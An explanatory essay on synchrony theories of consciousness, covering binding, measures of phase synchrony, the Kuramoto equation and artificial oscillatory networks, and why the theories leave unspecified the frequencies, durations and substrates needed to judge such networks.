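# What synchrony theories of consciousness leave unspecified, and why they cannot yet judge artificial networks

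## Binding, oscillation and the theories that link them to consciousness

According to synchrony theories of consciousness, a conscious experience depends on separate groups of neurons being active in time with one another. These theories grew out of vision research in the 1980s and 1990s, and out of the narrower question of how the brain joins information that it processes in different places. The best-known version comes from *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990), which proposed that a person becomes aware of an object when the neurons responding to it fire together, roughly 40 times a second. Later authors changed the frequencies, required synchrony over longer distances, or gave synchrony a different role.

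All these theories describe brains, but engineers now also build artificial networks whose units oscillate and synchronize. Whether the theories apply to these networks depends on details such as frequencies, distances and materials, which theorists mostly had no reason to specify because the brain already fixes them.

### The binding problem

Suppose someone watches a red ball roll to the left while a green ball rolls to the right. In the visual system of monkeys, and probably of people, neurons in area V4 respond mainly to colour and shape, while neurons in area MT respond mainly to motion and depth. The scene therefore activates four populations of neurons, one each for red, green, leftward motion and rightward motion. The same four populations would be active if the red ball rolled right and the green ball left, yet nobody watching would confuse the two scenes.

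Binding is the joining of separately processed features, such as colour and motion, into one perceived object. The binding problem is the question of how the brain does this. Visual neurons respond best to stimuli in a particular part of the visual field, which helps to separate the features of a red ball from those of a green one. But neurons in higher visual areas respond to stimuli over much larger regions, so location becomes a poorer guide to which features belong together.

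The brain could in principle keep a dedicated neuron for every combination of features, such as one for red and leftward and another for green and rightward. Crick and Koch thought this hopeless as a general solution, since the possible combinations of depth, motion, colour, orientation and position vastly outnumber the neurons available. They did allow that some binding works more or less this way. A neuron that responds to a tilted line already binds a set of points, through wiring that genes and early development lay down, and years of reading may build strong connections for the letters of the alphabet. That left combinations a person has never met before, which the brain must bind quickly and unbind when the scene changes. In their example of a friend talking, the motion of the face, its hue and the sound of the words activate neurons in different parts of the cortex, which must somehow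 carry a common label for as long as the listener attends to that friend.

### Frequency, phase and two measures of synchrony

An oscillation is a repeating rise and fall in a quantity, such as the voltage an electrode picks up near a group of neurons. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz), so one cycle at 40 Hz takes 25 milliseconds. Neuroscientists divide brain rhythms into frequency bands, including theta, at roughly 4 to 8 Hz, and gamma, at roughly 30 to 100 Hz, although the limits given for gamma vary.

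Phase is the point an oscillation has reached in its cycle, written as an angle from 0° to 360°. Synchrony is a stable timing relation between two or more units. In the strict sense, the units reach the same phase together. The looser sense includes signals with a constant lag, such as one that always trails another by a quarter of a cycle, even though the two never peak at the same moment. Two neurons can also be synchronous without oscillating if they fire at the same irregular times.

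Two numbers put a size on this. The phase-locking value says how constant the phase difference between two signals is:

phase-locking value = |(1/T) Σₜ exp(i(φ₁(t) − φ₂(t)))|

Here φ₁(t) and φ₂(t) are the phases of the two signals at moment t, and T is the number of moments. The term exp(iθ) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction θ. The value is the length of the average of these arrows, with one arrow for each phase difference. If the difference is 90° at each of four moments, every arrow points the same way and the value is 1, even though the signals are never at the same phase. Differences of 0°, 0°, 90° and 90° give 0.71. With differences of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the arrows cancel out and the value is 0.

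The order parameter, which comes from the physics of coupled oscillators, says how closely a whole population shares one phase at a given moment:

order parameter = |(1/N) Σₖ exp(iφₖ)|

The arrows now represent the phases φₖ of N units. If four units are all at 0°, their average arrow has length 1. If three are at 0° and one is at 180°, the length is 0.5, because the opposing arrow cancels one of the others and leaves two arrows out of four. If two are at 0° and two are at 180°, the length is 0.

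The two rolling balls are an example of that last case. Suppose the neurons for red and for leftward motion fire together, and those for green and for rightward motion fire together half a cycle later. At 40 Hz, the first pair fires at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the second at 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5. This timing correctly sorts the features into two objects. Yet the order parameter of the four populations is 0, and the phase-locking value is 1 for every pair, including red and green, because a fixed half-cycle offset is as constant as no offset. An order parameter of 1 would mean that all four features had merged into one object. A high score on either measure therefore doesn't show by itself that a system is binding features correctly, and one has to look at the phase differences as well.

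### Correlated firing as the proposed answer

Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, gave the idea of a timing label its influential form. He traced the difficulties of the brain theory of his day to its inability to express relations between active cells, for instance that they represent parts of the same object. He proposed that synapses, the connections between neurons, switch quickly between conducting and non-conducting states, and that correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals control the switch. Cells that fire together would briefly connect and act as a unit, while cells that fire at unrelated times would lose their connection.

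The proposal has two components, a fast change in synapses and the use of correlated firing to label what belongs together. Crick and Koch noted nine years later that nobody had yet observed the fast change in synapses. Later theories adopted the idea of correlated firing as a label. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, a critical review of the hypothesis, explained that it requires each neuron to carry two distinct signals at once. One indicates how effective the stimulus in the neuron's patch of the visual field is, and the other tags the neuron as a member of a particular assembly. On the usual account, the rate of firing carries the first signal and the timing carries the second.

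Experimental support came in 1989, when Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and two colleagues in Frankfurt reported recordings from the visual cortex of cats shown moving bars of light. They had already found that neurons there respond rhythmically, at 40 to 60 Hz, and that cells within one column (a small vertical group of cells with similar preferences) do so in synchrony. They now found that cells in separate columns could also synchronise, on average with no phase difference. How well they synchronised depended on the distance between them, their preferred orientations, and properties of the stimulus as a whole.

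The standard illustration came from a pair of neurons about 7 millimetres apart. When a single long bar swept across the regions to which the two cells responded, the cells oscillated at about 50 Hz in close correlation. When two shorter, separate bars swept across the same regions, the correlation was much weaker. Each neuron had a moving bar to respond to in both conditions, but the stimulus was one object in the first and two in the second. Von der Malsburg's idea predicts this pattern, and Crick and Koch thought it more telling than the fact that distant cells can synchronise.

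This evidence bears directly on binding and only indirectly on consciousness. Most of the cats in these early experiments were lightly anaesthetised, and as Crick and Koch conceded, their exact state of awareness was unknown. Experimenters had seen similar oscillations in alert cats, so the anaesthetic probably did not cause them. But if an anaesthetised cat's cortex can mark two ends of a bar as one object, then either the cat was still aware of something or synchrony can group features without awareness. Also, only some of the active neurons took part in the oscillations. The theories below add, in different ways, the claim that someone experiences the grouped features.

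### Five theories and the values they give

Crick and Koch proposed that synchrony links attention to short-term memory. Attention first selects a location in the scene, probably by a winner-take-all contest on a map of how conspicuous each place is. Feedback pathways, perhaps through the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and from the cortex), then start or synchronise oscillations at the matching places in the areas for colour, shape and motion. The synchronised set enters working memory, which holds a handful of items for some seconds. They put the frequency at "probably" 40 to 70 Hz, referred to 40 Hz oscillations for convenience, and gave 35 to 75 Hz as the range on any one occasion. They estimated that becoming conscious of something simple takes 50 to 250 milliseconds, or two to ten cycles at 40 Hz. They also guessed that only a few distinct oscillations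 can coexist, which would explain why people can attend to so little at once.

In the 1990s, Rodolfo Llinás, a neurophysiologist in New York, and his colleagues developed a theory that gives the thalamus a much larger role. Neurons in the thalamus and the cortex connect in loops, and both have electrical properties that favour oscillation near 40 Hz, so the loops resonate. Some thalamic nuclei pass on specific sensory content; others project widely over the cortex and supply a common context. On this view, consciousness arises when the two kinds of input coincide in time at cortical cells. As evidence, Llinás cited magnetic recordings from human subjects that showed coherent activity near 40 Hz in waking and dreaming, and much less in deep sleep. The theory specifies a frequency and an anatomy. The coincidence it requires differs slightly from what the cat experiments measured, because it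 is between two streams of input arriving at a cell rather than just between two cells that respond to the same bar.

The biologist Francisco Varela and his colleagues started from what they called the large-scale integration problem, which is how a brain with scattered, specialised regions produces one unified cognitive moment. In a 2001 review, they argued that the most plausible mechanism is temporary links between distant regions, and that phase synchrony forms these links. They were unusually precise about what counts as synchrony. Two signals are synchronous if their rhythms coincide, whatever their amplitudes, so a faint oscillation counts as much as a strong one. They were much less strict about frequency than Crick and Koch, allowing synchrony in several bands and leaving the interplay of slow and fast rhythms to later research. They also admitted that the evidence was mostly correlational.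 A "cognitive moment" is a broader notion than a conscious experience, and Varela developed the connection to experience more fully in other writings.

Wolf Singer, from the cat experiments, and the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni give synchrony the largest role of all. *Singer and Melloni's Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary on the science and philosophy website Closer to Truth that Melloni checked in July 2025, presents the current form of their theory. It holds that conscious perception occurs only when distant, functionally specialised brain areas synchronise, typically in the gamma band and often at a pace set by slower theta rhythms. Gamma synchrony updates the content of experience, and theta oscillations help to maintain it. In experiments comparing seen and unseen stimuli, Singer and Melloni find brief, precisely timed bursts of long-distance synchrony for the seen ones, while unconscious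 processing, even of a word's meaning, stays local. The summary gives no figures for how brief, precise or distant this synchrony is. It suggests that the sense of presence may be just what it feels like for large neural systems to synchronise. In this theory, synchrony does not merely serve a further stage, such as entry into working memory.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz starts with a psychological theory of consciousness and then proposes how the brain implements it. According to Mole's review of *The Conscious Brain*, Prinz holds that consciousness occurs when and only when an integrated representation of a stimulus, as perceived from a particular point of view, becomes available to working memory. Prinz calls this process attention. These representations are "intermediate", which in vision means that they represent surfaces and shapes at various distances rather than isolated edges or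 abstract categories. Prinz claims that, in the brain, a representation becomes available to working memory when the population of neurons carrying it fires in synchrony in the gamma range.

Prinz cannot treat gamma as merely a local detail of human wiring. Mole describes an experiment in which people used the orientation of a masked, unseen stimulus to guess whether a second stimulus was tilted relative to it, which looks like working memory without consciousness. Prinz replies that the unseen stimulus was in a different short-term store, and the argument for a second store depends on differences in physical mechanism, so the reply fails without the neuroscience. It is much less clear how closely a different kind of system would have to copy that neuroscience, and Mole notes that Prinz leaves open even whether the working memory of octopuses and their relatives produces consciousness.

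### What the first theorists already knew was missing

Crick and Koch acknowledged these gaps themselves. They described their theory as "a program for research rather than a detailed model" and listed what they did not know about the oscillations, including how quickly an oscillation builds up, how long it persists, whether several frequencies or phases can be present at the same time, and which cortical areas show oscillations at all. They wrote of neurons firing in "semi-synchrony" but gave no threshold for it.

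They also played down the 40 Hz figure, writing that the main theoretical requirement is correlated firing and that oscillation is probably the easiest way to get it. They had two reasons for thinking that a 40 Hz rhythm would achieve more than the same amount of random firing. Spikes that arrive at a neuron simultaneously have a larger effect on it, and a rhythm may set off resonances at the same frequency elsewhere. The first reason holds for any coincident spikes, rhythmic or not, while the second applies only where other circuits happen to favour 40 Hz. The paper can therefore be read either as allowing a system with correlated but irregular firing to qualify, based on its stated requirement, or as excluding it, based on its stated frequency.

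Besides the "working awareness" that depends on synchrony, Crick and Koch very tentatively proposed a "fleeting awareness", which summaries tend to omit. They proposed it to account for the richness of a scene beyond the spot a person is attending to. It would have a large capacity, last a fraction of a second, and contain only features that inborn or overlearned wiring already binds. Their account does not require synchrony for this kind of awareness. If fleeting awareness exists, which they were not sure of, then awareness can occur without synchrony even according to the theory's founding statement.

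By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that synchronised firing, at 40 Hz or otherwise, was sufficient for consciousness. They now proposed that neurons form competing coalitions, that a person is conscious of whatever the winning coalition represents, and that synchrony probably helps a coalition that is still forming to beat its rivals. When a person sees a single bar in an empty field, there may be no serious competition and hence no synchrony. A coalition that has already won may also keep going without synchrony, at least for a time. On this view synchrony is neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness, so measuring it alone would settle little about whether any system, biological or not, is conscious.

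The other theorists did not follow them, and their versions still need values. Even the choice of quantity is open. In *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, Singer lists space, amplitude, oscillation frequency and phase as dimensions in which the cortex can code information, and a system could be orderly in one of these and disorderly in the rest.

A further question, which hardly arises for a brain, is whether the phase must belong to a physical oscillation. In a neuron it does, because a measurable quantity such as a voltage rises and falls. A computer program can instead store the phase as a number and keep updating it, while no part of the machine oscillates at that phase. The remark in Closer to Truth that consciousness arises in the dynamical configuration and not in the anatomical substrate is directed at theories that place consciousness in particular brain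 areas. It does not imply that a stored phase would be enough, since a dynamical configuration of neurons is still physical. Crick and Koch came closest to the subject in their last paragraph, where they expected much of the mystery to disappear once people could build machines with complex, rapidly changing and highly parallel activity and understand in detail how they behave. They did not offer a way to tell whether such a machine would be conscious.

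The table compares the five theories, as described above, on the five open questions. An empty cell means that the theory as stated gives no value.

| Theory | Which frequencies? | How long and how strongly? | How many units, how far apart? | Which quantity? | Is a stored phase enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | Probably 40–70 Hz | 50–250 ms to become conscious; "semi-synchrony" | Neurons in many cortical areas | Timing of spikes | |
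| Llinás | About 40 Hz | | Loops between thalamus and cortex | Coincidence of two inputs at cortical cells | |
| Varela | Several bands | One "cognitive moment" | Distant regions | Phase, whatever the amplitude | |
| Singer and Melloni | Typically gamma, often paced by theta | Brief, precisely timed bursts | Distant, specialised areas | Timing of oscillating assemblies | |
| Prinz | Gamma | | The population carrying an intermediate-level representation | Timing of firing within that population | |

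## Artificial networks that synchronise by design

Most artificial networks that synchronise use some version of an equation that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published in 1975 to describe populations of coupled oscillators. An ordinary artificial neuron, or threshold unit, adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) explains that the result represents a neuron's average firing rate and carries no information about timing. A Kuramoto unit has only a phase, so it carries timing but no rate, whereas binding by synchrony, in Shadlen and Movshon's account, needs neurons that carry both.

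### The Kuramoto equation

For unit i, the equation is:

dφᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ)

The left side is the speed at which the unit's phase φᵢ advances. The natural frequency ωᵢ is the speed it would have on its own, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength with which unit j acts on unit i. If unit j is ahead by less than half a cycle, the sine is positive and unit i speeds up. If unit j is behind, unit i slows down. A negative Jᵢⱼ reverses both effects and drives the two towards opposite phases.

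A computer solves the equation in small steps. At each step, it calculates the right side for each oscillator, multiplies it by the step size and adds the result to that oscillator's phase. For example, two oscillators might start at 0° and 90°, with natural frequencies of 0, couplings of 1 and a step size of 0.25. The change in phase is in radians, and one radian is about 57.3°.

- Step 1: the sine of 90° is 1, so each oscillator moves 0.25 radians, or 14.3°, towards the other. They are now at 14.3° and 75.7°, which is 61.4° apart.
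- Step 2: the sine of 61.4° is 0.88, so each moves 12.6°. They are at 26.9° and 63.1°, 36.2° apart.
- Step 3: the sine of 36.2° is 0.59, so each moves 8.5°. They are at 35.4° and 54.6°, just over 19° apart.

The order parameter rises from 0.71 at the start to 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99. With more steps, both phases come to rest at 45°, where the oscillators are perfectly synchronous but neither is oscillating. If both had the same natural frequency above 0, they would keep turning together, but the gap between them would close in the same way, because the sine depends only on the difference in phase.

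With unequal natural frequencies, the gap may never close. For two oscillators with the same coupling J in both directions, the gap stops changing when

sin(gap) = (ω₂ − ω₁) / 2J

If J is 1 and the natural frequencies differ by 1 radian per unit of time, the gap settles at 30°. The faster oscillator then stays a twelfth of a cycle ahead, which is synchrony in the looser sense, with a phase-locking value of 1. If the frequencies differ by more than 2, the equation has no solution, because a sine cannot exceed 1, and the faster oscillator keeps lapping the slower one. The unit of time has no fixed length in seconds.

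### Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known recent network of this kind. An ordinary phase is a point on a circle, but each unit in this network is a point on a sphere, or equivalently an arrow of length 1 with two or more coordinates. Miyato and colleagues used four coordinates for finding objects in images. With two coordinates, no input and the simplest kind of connection, the network's update rule reduces to Kuramoto's equation.

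One test set, CLEVRTex, contains computer-drawn scenes of up to ten textured objects. The network divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and assigns 64 units to each patch, so each layer has 16,384 units. It also computes a fixed input arrow for each unit from that unit's patch. The units start out pointing in random directions.

In each update, the program adds a unit's input arrow to the weighted arrows of the units connected to it. It discards the part of this sum that lies along the unit's own direction, since that part could only make the arrow longer or shorter, and keeps the sideways part, which turns it. It then adds the unit's own rotation (the counterpart of the natural frequency), moves the arrow a small step in the resulting direction, and rescales it to length 1. Training sets the connection weights, the rotations and the step size. On CLEVRTex, the layer runs eight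 updates.

The readout forms weighted sums of the final arrows and records only the length of each sum, which becomes an input to the next layer. The more closely the arrows align, the longer the sum. Turning every arrow by the same angle would not change their alignment, so a readout based on lengths can ignore the turn. Miyato and colleagues wanted this property because they found that, after a certain number of updates, successive patterns differ only by such a turn.

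The network is trained without information about where the objects are. It learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. The experimenters then sorted the output features into clusters and compared the clusters with the true outlines of the objects. On their main score, which leaves out the background, random clusters would get 0 and a perfect match would get 100.

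A two-layer network scored 80.5 on CLEVRTex. A comparison network that replaced the oscillators with repeated ordinary self-attention, the operation at the core of most language models, scored 76.3. Removing both the sideways projection and the rescaling from the original design lowered the score to 66.2, while removing only the projection lowered it to 79.0. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from letting the arrows change length. The scores show that it helps to let each unit vary only in direction, but they don't isolate the effect of synchrony, because the units still influence one another in every version.

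The version with two coordinates, whose units come closest to having a phase in the ordinary sense, scored only 44.6 because it failed to fit even its training data. The version that works on this task has no single angle per unit, so the two measures of synchrony from the previous section would need adapting to apply to it. Miyato and colleagues' best result on CLEVRTex, 88.5, isn't comparable with the scores above because it came from a larger network and a technique for producing finer feature maps. The best competitor trained from scratch, which gives each object its own compartment, reached 92.9.

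A Sudoku experiment shows more of how the synchrony develops. Each state of the network has an energy, a number that is lower the better the arrows fit their inputs and connections. On puzzles like those in training, the energy roughly levelled off after about 32 updates. On harder puzzles with fewer given digits, it kept falling, and more updates raised the share of solved puzzles from 17% to 52%. When the experimenters also started each puzzle from 4,096 random states and kept the answer with the lowest energy, the share reached 89.5%. The network thus does better the longer it moves towards a resting arrangement, although the program always stops it after a fixed number of updates.

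Fanaskov and Oseledets object that the design mixes Kuramoto updates with standard layers and has little theory behind it. Miyato and colleagues themselves note that an arrow of fixed length can't indicate that a feature is absent, whereas a real neuron can do so by not firing.

### Complex-valued networks

Complex-valued networks avoid that problem. A complex number has a size, or amplitude, as well as a phase. The amplitude can encode how strongly a feature is present, and the phase can encode which object the feature belongs to, which restores the two signals of the binding hypothesis.

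*Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) traces how the approach developed. Reichert and Serre (2013) trained an ordinary network and added phases only when they tested it, so synchrony played no part in learning. Features of the same object tended to fall into phase. Löwe and colleagues (2022) used complex numbers during training as well, in a network that reconstructs images of several objects. Neither group added a rule that pushes units into phase, so any synchrony emerged from the task and the network's operations. Later researchers found this synchrony hard to achieve except in simple images with few objects.

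Muzellec and colleagues built a synchronising rule into KomplexNet, a network that classifies images containing two handwritten digits. Its first layer has 8,192 units, each with an amplitude computed from the image and a phase that starts at random. Over 15 steps, a Kuramoto rule draws each unit's phase towards the phases of some neighbouring units, with learned strengths, while a weaker general force pushes phases apart. Units with larger amplitudes have more influence. After each step, the phases and amplitudes pass through the remaining layers, where inputs that are out of phase count for less.

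In successful runs, the units for one digit share a phase and the units for the other have the opposite phase, like the neurons for the red and green balls. To teach the network this arrangement, the experimenters gave it masks showing which pixels belonged to which digit and penalised it when phases varied within a digit or failed to cancel between digits. They did not assign a particular phase to each kind of digit, so 9s in different images can have different phases.

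KomplexNet starts out less accurate than an equivalent network without phases and overtakes it after about seven steps. When digits overlap or the image is noisy, it ends up 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate. Muzellec and colleagues also ran it for more steps than in training and found that the synchronised state stayed stable. They assumed a single frequency for simplicity, and their update rule has no term for a natural frequency. The phases settle and then stay fixed, as in the worked example, so the ongoing oscillation they are supposed to belong to is only an interpretation.

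*GASPnet* (Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues, 2025), from much the same group, takes the idea further. All the channels at one position in a layer share a phase, except in the last two layers, where every unit has its own. Phases anywhere in the network can act on one another, with a strength that depends on how well the activity at the two places matches. The phases then regulate the signals between successive layers. On the two-digit task, the network multiplies a signal by 1 plus the cosine of the phase difference, which doubles it when the phases agree, leaves it unchanged at 90° and blocks it when they are opposite. The program runs six steps, and again the phase update has no natural frequency. Alamia and colleagues found that GASPnet, trained on clean images, beat a network of similar size on test images with random noise from the third step on. The two did about equally well on clean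 images.

### Synchronisation inside attention

In 2026 researchers began to put synchronisation into the attention layers of language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each token, an attention layer computes how much weight to give other tokens and combines information from them using those weights.

Hays (2026), in *Selective Synchronization Attention*, derives these weights from the condition under which two oscillators lock. Each token gets a set of natural frequencies and a set of phases. Instead of simulating oscillators step by step, the layer uses a formula for the state in which they would end up:

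weight = J √(1 − (Δω / KrJ)²)

Here Δω is the difference between the frequencies of two tokens, K is a learned constant, r is the order parameter of all the tokens, and J is a coupling that shrinks as Δω grows. If Δω exceeds KrJ, the pair could not lock, so the weight is 0. For example, if Kr is 2 and J is exp(−Δω²), tokens with equal frequencies get a weight of 1, tokens whose frequencies differ by 0.5 get 0.74, and tokens whose frequencies differ by 1 get 0.

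The phases of the two tokens enter the formula only through r, which is the same for every pair. Two tokens with the same frequencies therefore get full weight even if their phases are opposite. The layer gives more weight to pairs that would synchronise if they were oscillators. Hays has so far tested only single blocks with random weights and has yet to train on language. Even in this untrained state the order parameter was about 0.85, because small random weights put all the phases near zero. A high order parameter can thus come from how a network was initialised, before it has learned to bind anything.

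The trained model in *Kuramoto Attention* (Nunley, 2026) does use the current phases. Each token has a set of phases. The layer selects earlier tokens whose phases match, then moves each phase towards the weighted average of the phases it selected. For fixed attention weights, this movement is exactly the sum of sines in Kuramoto's equation. A learned factor scales the movement and can reverse its sign, so the layer can also push phases apart. The natural frequencies are rates per position in the text, and they set how far the phases shift per token of distance before the layer compares them. The main model has four layers, each with one synchronisation update, and handles 256 tokens at a time.

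Nunley trained versions with 1 million and 5 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and compared them with ordinary transformers of equal size. They were scored by the number of bits needed to encode each character, where lower is better. On computer code, the larger version averaged 1.127 against the transformer's 1.137. On text from Wikipedia, its median was better than the transformer's but its mean was worse, because one of six runs went badly. The smaller version did worse than its transformer on both code and Wikipedia. So the synchronising layer does roughly as well as ordinary attention at this scale.

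Nunley also measured the phases and found that the order parameter of all the tokens fell with depth, while the order parameter of the tokens that a given token attends to, weighted by attention, stayed near 1 in every layer. This could mean that tokens form many small synchronous groups, as binding would require. But attention already gives more weight to tokens with matching phases, and if nearly all the weight falls on one token, the weighted value is close to 1 whatever the phases of the others.

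### A spiking network

*From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (Dan and Wu, 2026) presents S²-Net, the design whose vocabulary is closest to that of the brain. Each spiking unit has a simulated membrane potential that builds up with input. When the potential crosses a threshold, the unit spikes, and the program records a 1. Every spiking unit has a partner that carries phases and follows a version of Kuramoto's equation. Each pair of these partners has a lag, so connected partners tend to settle at a set distance from each other rather than at the same phase. A partner's phase from two steps earlier opens or closes a gate on its spiking unit, whose membrane potential updates only when the gate is open. The spikes in turn help to set the lags.

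In a test with two squares of different brightness, the order parameter within each square rose to about 1, while the order parameter for both squares together fell to about 0, as expected for two well-separated objects. With the connection map and the lags switched off, both values went to 1 and the objects merged.

Most of the other tests used recordings from brain scanners. In one, the network had 116 units, one for each brain region, and ran for 405 time points while it identified which of nine conditions a person was in. It got 88.7% right, compared with 88.6% for the best earlier spiking network. On a dementia data set, Dan and Wu report about 64%, well above the other spiking networks but only one percentage point above Mamba, a sequence model without oscillators.

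Dan and Wu justify their lags and delays by noting that synchrony in the brain is partial and short-lived. They prove, however, that when the input changes slowly, the phases converge on a stable, phase-locked arrangement. The proof omits the natural frequencies. If synchrony in S²-Net is transient, that is probably because changing input keeps disturbing a system that would otherwise settle.

### The six systems compared

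All these authors take inspiration from neuroscience, and Dan and Wu write of cognition emerging from coordinated spiking. The authors variously claim that their networks group features better, are more accurate, resist noise or use a mechanism that is easier to interpret. None of them presents their network as conscious.

In every case the phase is a number that a digital processor stores and updates, and the membrane potential in S²-Net is also a number, not a voltage. Hays suggests that analogue oscillator circuits could carry out the computation physically, but the tests ran on an ordinary graphics processor. The table covers only networks with explicit phases, so it omits the Continuous Thought Machine, which measures synchrony between the activity histories of its units, and ordinary transformers, in which tokens can also cluster. The figures in the first row are for the CLEVRTex test,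 and those in the last row are for the nine-condition test.

| System | What the phase is | Steps | Units that couple | Transient or at rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons | Direction of an arrow with four coordinates | 8 in each of two layers | 16,384 per layer, across the whole image | Approaches a stable pattern; stops after a fixed count |
| KomplexNet | Angle of a complex number | 15 | 8,192 in the first layer, attraction mainly between neighbours | At rest; stable when run longer |
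| GASPnet | One angle per position in a layer, or per unit in the last two layers | 6 | All phases in the network | Builds up over the six steps |
| Selective Synchronization Attention | A set of angles per token | None; uses a formula | All pairs of tokens whose frequencies are close enough | Assumes a steady state |
| Kuramoto Attention | A bank of angles per token | 1 in each of four layers | Up to 256 tokens, each with earlier ones | One update per layer, with no run to a resting state |
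| S²-Net | Four angles per unit | 405 | 116, along anatomical connections | Settles if the input changes slowly |

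## Which frequencies count, and in what units

Time in the networks in the last section is counted in updates, whereas synchrony theories that specify a frequency give it in cycles per second. To compare the two, we need to know which frequencies matter in a brain, and whether they matter because of the number of cycles per second or for some other reason. Neuroscientists still disagree about which frequencies matter, and they rarely need to ask about the unit as long as they study only brains.

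### Gamma or beta?

Crick and Koch qualified their range of 40 to 70 Hz with the words "at least in the cat", but also mentioned some evidence from people. A sharp click evokes four to six cycles of a wave in the brain, each lasting about 25 milliseconds, and other researchers had claimed that this wave disappears when an anaesthetised patient loses consciousness. Crick and Koch thought this deserved more work.

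Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded brain activity more directly, through electrodes that doctors had implanted in the brains of ten people with epilepsy for medical reasons. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds. On some trials a patterned image, called a mask, followed the word and made it invisible. Without the mask, the patients could read it. When they sorted the words by emotional meaning, they did no better than chance with the masked words and well above chance with the visible ones. The experimenters also ran the same trials with a blank screen in place of the word, and used them to subtract the activity that the masks caused by themselves.

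Gaillard and colleagues recorded from 176 sites and analyzed 1,283 pairs of sites. For each pair, they calculated how constant the phase difference was from trial to trial, a measure much like a phase-locking value but taken across trials instead of moments. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, masked and visible words both strengthened rhythms of 50 to 100 Hz, with no significant difference between them, so gamma activity can occur without awareness. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, the visible words, but not the masked ones, also increased synchrony between sites. The increase was in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz), with a peak around 20 Hz, and synchrony did not increase between 50 and 100 Hz. In the 72 pairs with one site in each half of the brain, beta synchrony rose for visible words and fell for masked ones.

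A theory that requires long-distance synchrony in the gamma band seems to imply that these patients were not conscious of words they could read. Singer and Melloni can avoid this implication because their theory, as summarised by Closer to Truth, places the synchrony only "typically" in gamma. The experiment is also limited, because most pairs of sites lay fairly close together and the experimenters could rarely compare the front of the brain with the back. In addition, the patients could do the task only when they saw the word, so some of the beta synchrony may reflect judging the word rather than seeing it.

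Still, other experiments support the same conclusion. Gaillard and colleagues cite magnetic recordings of people who sometimes miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Seeing the second target correlated mainly with beta synchrony between frontal and parietal areas. They also cite work on cats and people that found synchrony between distant areas at even lower frequencies, from 4 to 12 Hz, which covers the theta and alpha bands.

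Distance may favour slower rhythms because signals take time to travel, perhaps 5 to 15 milliseconds between distant areas of the cortex. At 40 Hz, a delay of 12.5 milliseconds is half a cycle, so a signal that one area sends at its peak reaches the other at its trough. At 20 Hz, the same delay is only a quarter of a cycle. Gaillard and colleagues had expected gamma. They were testing global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. One computer simulation of that theory had produced rhythms at 20 to 100 Hz, and another at 40 to 45 Hz. But they explain that those figures depended on how long the programmers had assumed signals take to travel.

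### Gamma rhythms that change speed

Gamma frequency varies even within a single brain area. Ray and Maunsell (2010), in *Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use in computation*, showed striped patterns to awake monkeys and recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. The rhythm became faster as the contrast of the stripes increased. A conference abstract on the work, *Contrast dependent changes in Monkey V1 gamma frequency undermine its reliability in binding/control* (2010), gives a peak of about 38 Hz at 25% contrast and about 53 Hz at full contrast. When the contrast varied across one large pattern, groups of neurons only 0.4 millimetres apart oscillated at different frequencies.

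This is a difficulty for binding. If one end of an object drives neurons at 38 Hz and the other end drives neurons at 53 Hz, and nothing synchronizes the two groups, they drift in and out of phase 15 times a second. Ray and Maunsell concluded that gamma is a poor candidate for binding, at least in V1. They also found that gamma was weak, averaging less than a few per cent of total signal power, and suggested that it is a by-product of interactions between excitation and inhibition in local circuits.

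Two replies came from a group based mainly in the Netherlands. Roberts, Lowet and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Gamma Coherence between Macaque V1 and V2 by Dynamic Frequency Matching*, recorded from V1 and the next visual area, V2, at sites that responded to the same or nearly the same part of the image. As the contrast rose, the gamma frequency increased by about 25 Hz in both areas, and they remained coherent (synchronous in the looser sense) at every contrast. Even at constant contrast, the frequency drifted by about 15 Hz, and it did so together in both areas. So two areas can stay coherent without a fixed frequency. But both areas were responding to the same contrast, so the study doesn't show what happens when the contrast varies across an object.

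Lowet, Roberts and colleagues (2017) studied that harder case in *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1*. They recorded from pairs of sites 1 to 6 millimetres apart while each site responded to a different contrast, and found partial synchrony. The phase difference between two sites kept drifting, but it drifted more slowly near a preferred value, so the sites spent more time near that value. Lowet and colleagues compare this to two cyclists on a circular track, where the slower one can keep up for a while by riding in the other's slipstream. In one pair about 2.5 millimetres apart, the phase-locking value was 0.32 when the frequencies differed by 4.8 Hz and 0.51 when they differed by 2.8 Hz. In a pair 5 millimetres apart, with a difference of 5 Hz, it was 0.11.

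A noisy version of Kuramoto's equation predicted these values well on average, but much less well for single pairs. However, the frequencies in this experiment differed by no more than about 6 Hz, and the estimated pull between sites was only 1 to 2 Hz. If the pull is that weak, neurons at 38 and 53 Hz would hardly synchronise. Ray and Maunsell's objection therefore still applies to objects whose contrast varies a lot, unless later visual areas smooth out the difference.

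None of the three experiments is a good test of Crick and Koch's theory in particular, because in that theory attention starts or synchronises the oscillations. Ray and Maunsell's monkeys were attending to something on the other side of the screen, and Roberts and colleagues' monkeys were probably ignoring the stripes.

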